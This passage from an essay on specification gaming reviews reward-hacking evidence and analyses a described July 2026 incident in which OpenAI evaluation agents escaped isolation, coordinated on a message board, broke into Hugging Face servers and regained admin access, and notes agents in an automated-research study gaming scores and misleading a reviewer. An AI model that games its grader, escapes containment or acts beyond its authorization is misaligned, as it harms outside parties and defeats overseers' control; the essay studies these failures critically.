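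The evidence on cheating is less consistent. Newer Claude models cheated less than an older one in ImpossibleBench, but Opus 4.6, which is newer still, often tried to cheat on METR's MirrorCode tasks. The two sets of tasks are too different for the results to be read as one trend. A newer model may cheat less on familiar tasks and still cheat often on harder ones, where honest work is more likely to fail.

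In its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports an improvement that it tentatively attributes to updated training environments. It has also been fixing or removing environments that encourage misbehavior, and has added tests for the behaviors involved, including a security exercise with no permitted solution. This is much like the noticing and correcting that Shah described. But Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

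### Automated researchers and reward hacking

The strongest recent evidence that fixes can be found quickly comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents invent training methods to fix ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models. One was reward hacking, which the agents tried to fix in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters.

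Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received scores from a separate evaluator and tried again. For each benchmark b, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed(b) = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalizes uneven results, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing the easy benchmarks and neglecting the rest. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%.

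The benchmarks for reward hacking tested whether the model would favor an answer rewarded by a revealed scoring method, and whether it would tamper with a grading rubric. The agents never saw the final test, a set of text adventures in which earning points conflicts with acting ethically. The leading method beat the untrained model on the unseen test for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models.

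These results are evidence against any claim that every fix for reward hacking fails outside the cases it was designed for. But the benchmarks cover known forms of the problem in short tasks, and none of them resembles a week of programming with an unnoticed flaw in the tests. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which produced the cheating in Anthropic's experiments. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog about the study has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title suits the evidence better because it is limited to "Well-characterized" failures and omits "Reliably".

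The fix for reward hacking also lowered the model's score on a set of school math problems by 10 points, or 20 more wrong answers out of 200. Anthropic nevertheless says in its summary that the methods improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". The method passed the capability check because only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted as failures.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more general concern that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect. This risk is greatest where the quality of the work is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues reduced it by choosing failures with established benchmarks, but this also means that their method can't be applied to a failure until someone has noticed it and found a way to measure it.

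Some of the agents cheated while looking for fixes. The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. This can work because scores are noisy. If the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the best of ten identical submissions would score about 4.6 points too high on average. Other agents disguised forbidden training data or misled the program that reviewed their proposals. Chen and colleagues excluded the cheating methods from their reported results but point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

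## What the Hugging Face incident shows about test environments

Most of the cheating described so far happened in toy environments. A skeptic can accept that it happened and still doubt that specification gaming will do serious harm, since a company would presumably find the problem before giving the system important work.

### The toy-environment objection

In 2023, Rose Hadshar asked other researchers for examples from systems in real use, because almost all the examples in existing collections came from demonstrations or toy environments. One person suggested the robot vacuum cleaner from the master list and two conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but said they didn't see what the chatbot had to do with specification gaming.

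Hadshar's review from the same year has a more serious example. A healthcare screening system introduced in 2019 had learned to predict the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how sick the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients, even when they had more chronic illnesses.

Hadshar considers the evidence for specification gaming strong, but leaves open whether it will become extreme enough to cause a catastrophe. She argues that a flaw would cause large-scale harm only if it were subtle enough that people still deployed the system where the stakes are high, yet produced behavior extremely far from what they intended. None of the cases known in 2023 was catastrophic. She interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI and none who are skeptical of it. Several of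 them said that evidence from current systems was only a small part of their reasons for concern, so criticism of the examples would not have changed their minds much.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a reason to expect the combination Hadshar describes to be rare. A system has to perform well on less critical work long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, and one that takes commands too literally would fail at that stage. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. They likewise forecast that agents like the boat would prove more ineffective than dangerous.

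In their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say more generally that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They add that controlling AI without first aligning its goals with ours "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

The argument depends on early tests revealing the fault, but Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay describes a test that missed one. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during validation its predictions partly repeated diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why cautious institutions are slow to adopt AI, but it also shows that a system can pass an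 early test because the test is flawed.

They also take for granted that a system can fail a test without harming anyone outside it. In July 2026, that assumption failed.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Its benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in an isolated environment without direct access to the internet. It had also switched off some safeguards to see the most the models could do.

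Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), give a second account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

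OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

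Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. An agent that had met others taking part was very likely to join, although most agents that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat. The fault might look uncommon when measured against all the agents launched. OpenAI withheld that exact number, but if it was 20,000 (an invented figure), 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

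### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark and may not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding ExploitGym's automatic grader.

The agents no longer needed the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full investigation, says that within four hours they had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym that let them work out the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced the benchmark, and inferred from it that the scorer would search their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended vulnerability. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to make a faked success look genuine,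 and many hoped that files at Hugging Face would show how the scorer checked transcripts.

OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag.

The evidence about motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. A language model labeled their reasoning and found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for around 60% of the agents and the solutions or transcripts for around 30%. This ranking is uncertain because most agents showed both interests, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for their analysis, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

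The transcripts show more clearly that at least two agents recognized this was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

### Whether this was specification gaming

OpenAI calls the behavior reward hacking. The agents tried to get a passing score on tasks they had not done, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its outputs with those of a hidden original. The agent obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a positive reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, on a site with no way to set the time. It took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time there. OpenAI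 reviewed past training and found that both cheating and this kind of tampering had become more common as training went on.

The doctored post fits the definition of specification gaming well, since the agent produced exactly what the instruction described. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well, because the instructions for ExploitGym allowed only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. An agent that ignores these instructions has broken the specification, which is the objection Steven Byrnes raised about models that cheat after a user tells them not to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

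The break-in also earned no points in itself, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. This is strange behavior for a system that pursues only its score. A partial explanation is that many of them had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they thought they had little to lose. OpenAI suspects that training models to work in teams also taught them to cooperate without being asked.

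One of the investigators wrote an essay that first appeared on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on the essay proposed a simpler description, in which the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and sharing information, hiding it or influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that.

This seems right about the break-in, which is easier to classify separately from the cheating. Submitting a known flag with a forged history would have been specification gaming, even though the check it was meant to fool existed only in the agents' reasoning. The break-in was part of the preparation for that, so Hugging Face was the victim of a search for an exploit, and the search did damage whether or not it succeeded. It may not have succeeded. Most of the leading agents stopped running abruptly early on July 12, and the investigators don't know whether they would have reached their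 goal. The master list collects successful exploits, so it has no obvious place for harm done while searching for one.

### Whether the test was to blame

A skeptic can point to plenty of mistakes in the setup. Most importantly, many of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

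ExploitGym's creators gave a higher estimate, that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Even 30% would be about 270 tasks, some 70 more than the number no model had solved. If both figures are right, models were credited with solving dozens of tasks that can't be solved in the intended way, so some of those earlier scores must have come from cheating.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This result resembles the comparison of different wordings in the chess and shutdown experiments and suggests that the setup accounts for much of the behavior. OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between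 agents all at once.

The instructions were, however, clear about the main point. A competent person with an impossible assignment would tell whoever assigned it. The investigators searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it, so the situation did not force agents to join.

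Some of the errors were also hard to avoid. Impossible tasks got into the benchmark because it is not always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited. OpenAI says that it can't ensure every problem in its enormous training runs is solvable as intended, and broken tasks had caused trouble before. On May 8, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. It tried and failed to break out to the internet to get them. Five days later, another agent used a stranger's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file. Neither agent was taking a cybersecurity test, so "outlier" is too strong a word for the underlying behavior.

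OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to the news site CyberScoop (2026). Designer error in the test setup explains why so many agents had a reason and an opportunity to cheat, but not why hundreds of them attacked another company after recognizing that their instructions did not allow it. If a designer error was behind the attack, it was in the training that had rewarded such behavior, and nobody had noticed it.

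### What late detection cost

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others, and the dates OpenAI itself gave support this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Responders to a security alert find agents using a message board, and advise that the evaluation need not stop |
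| July 5–6 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and closes the route they used |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| July 19 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
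| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

About 46 days passed between the first sighting of the behavior and the attack. OpenAI then took nine days to realize that it was responsible. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes this detail from a talk OpenAI gave in August.

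The repair of July 5–6 directly tests the claim that exploits are easy to fix once someone notices them. OpenAI noticed the exploit, closed the route and wiped the messages, but within about a day of the restart, agents had found another route and built another message board. As with Charles Ofria's digital organisms, the first fix removed one method but not the reason for using it. Those in charge of the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered, so they treated the problem as a security hole.

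OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but in its review after the incident it found new ways these models had been gaming their training tasks.

Much of the harm from the delay fell on Hugging Face, which had to find the intruders, lock them out and replace stolen credentials without knowing who they were. The delay also affected OpenAI's own systems. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service.

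This correction cost more than the earlier ones. In 2017, OpenAI fixed the simulated hand that fooled its judges by drawing some white lines. This time, it blocked ExploitGym entirely and rebuilt the systems that the agents had compromised. By July 23, it had shut down nearly all work that used the family of research models, and two days later it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so this presumably set aside a large investment in computing and research. In six days, the outside investigation alone used around $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

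### How much of the objection survives

Several facts support Narayanan and Kapoor. Nobody had given the research model any consequential work, and OpenAI shut it down once the company understood what had happened. OpenAI reports that the automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, a week before OpenAI made the connection. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that many defenses against misaligned AI would lie outside the AI system.

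Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about ineffective agents was half right. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied, and they spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. But within 13 hours of first running code at Hugging Face, they had administrator-level access to several of its server clusters. A system can be bad at achieving its goal and still endanger others while trying. Narayanan and Kapoor were, however, writing about agents trained to maximize a single score, like the boat, whereas these were language models with a broad knowledge of software.

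The claim that risks arise only at deployment is much harder to defend after July 2026. A model that OpenAI never meant to release harmed another company during a test. Hadshar made a similar assumption when she argued that a flaw must be subtle enough that people deploy the system anyway. These agents' flaws were not subtle, and people had seen some of them weeks earlier. Whether a test counts as a toy environment depends on how well it contains the system, and containment becomes harder to guarantee as models get better at attacking software.

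Hugging Face's losses were far from a catastrophe, so the incident does not settle how extreme specification gaming could become. One of the investigators still called the incident "a major warning shot" in the essay on Planned Obsolescence. Under the terms agreed with OpenAI, however, Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
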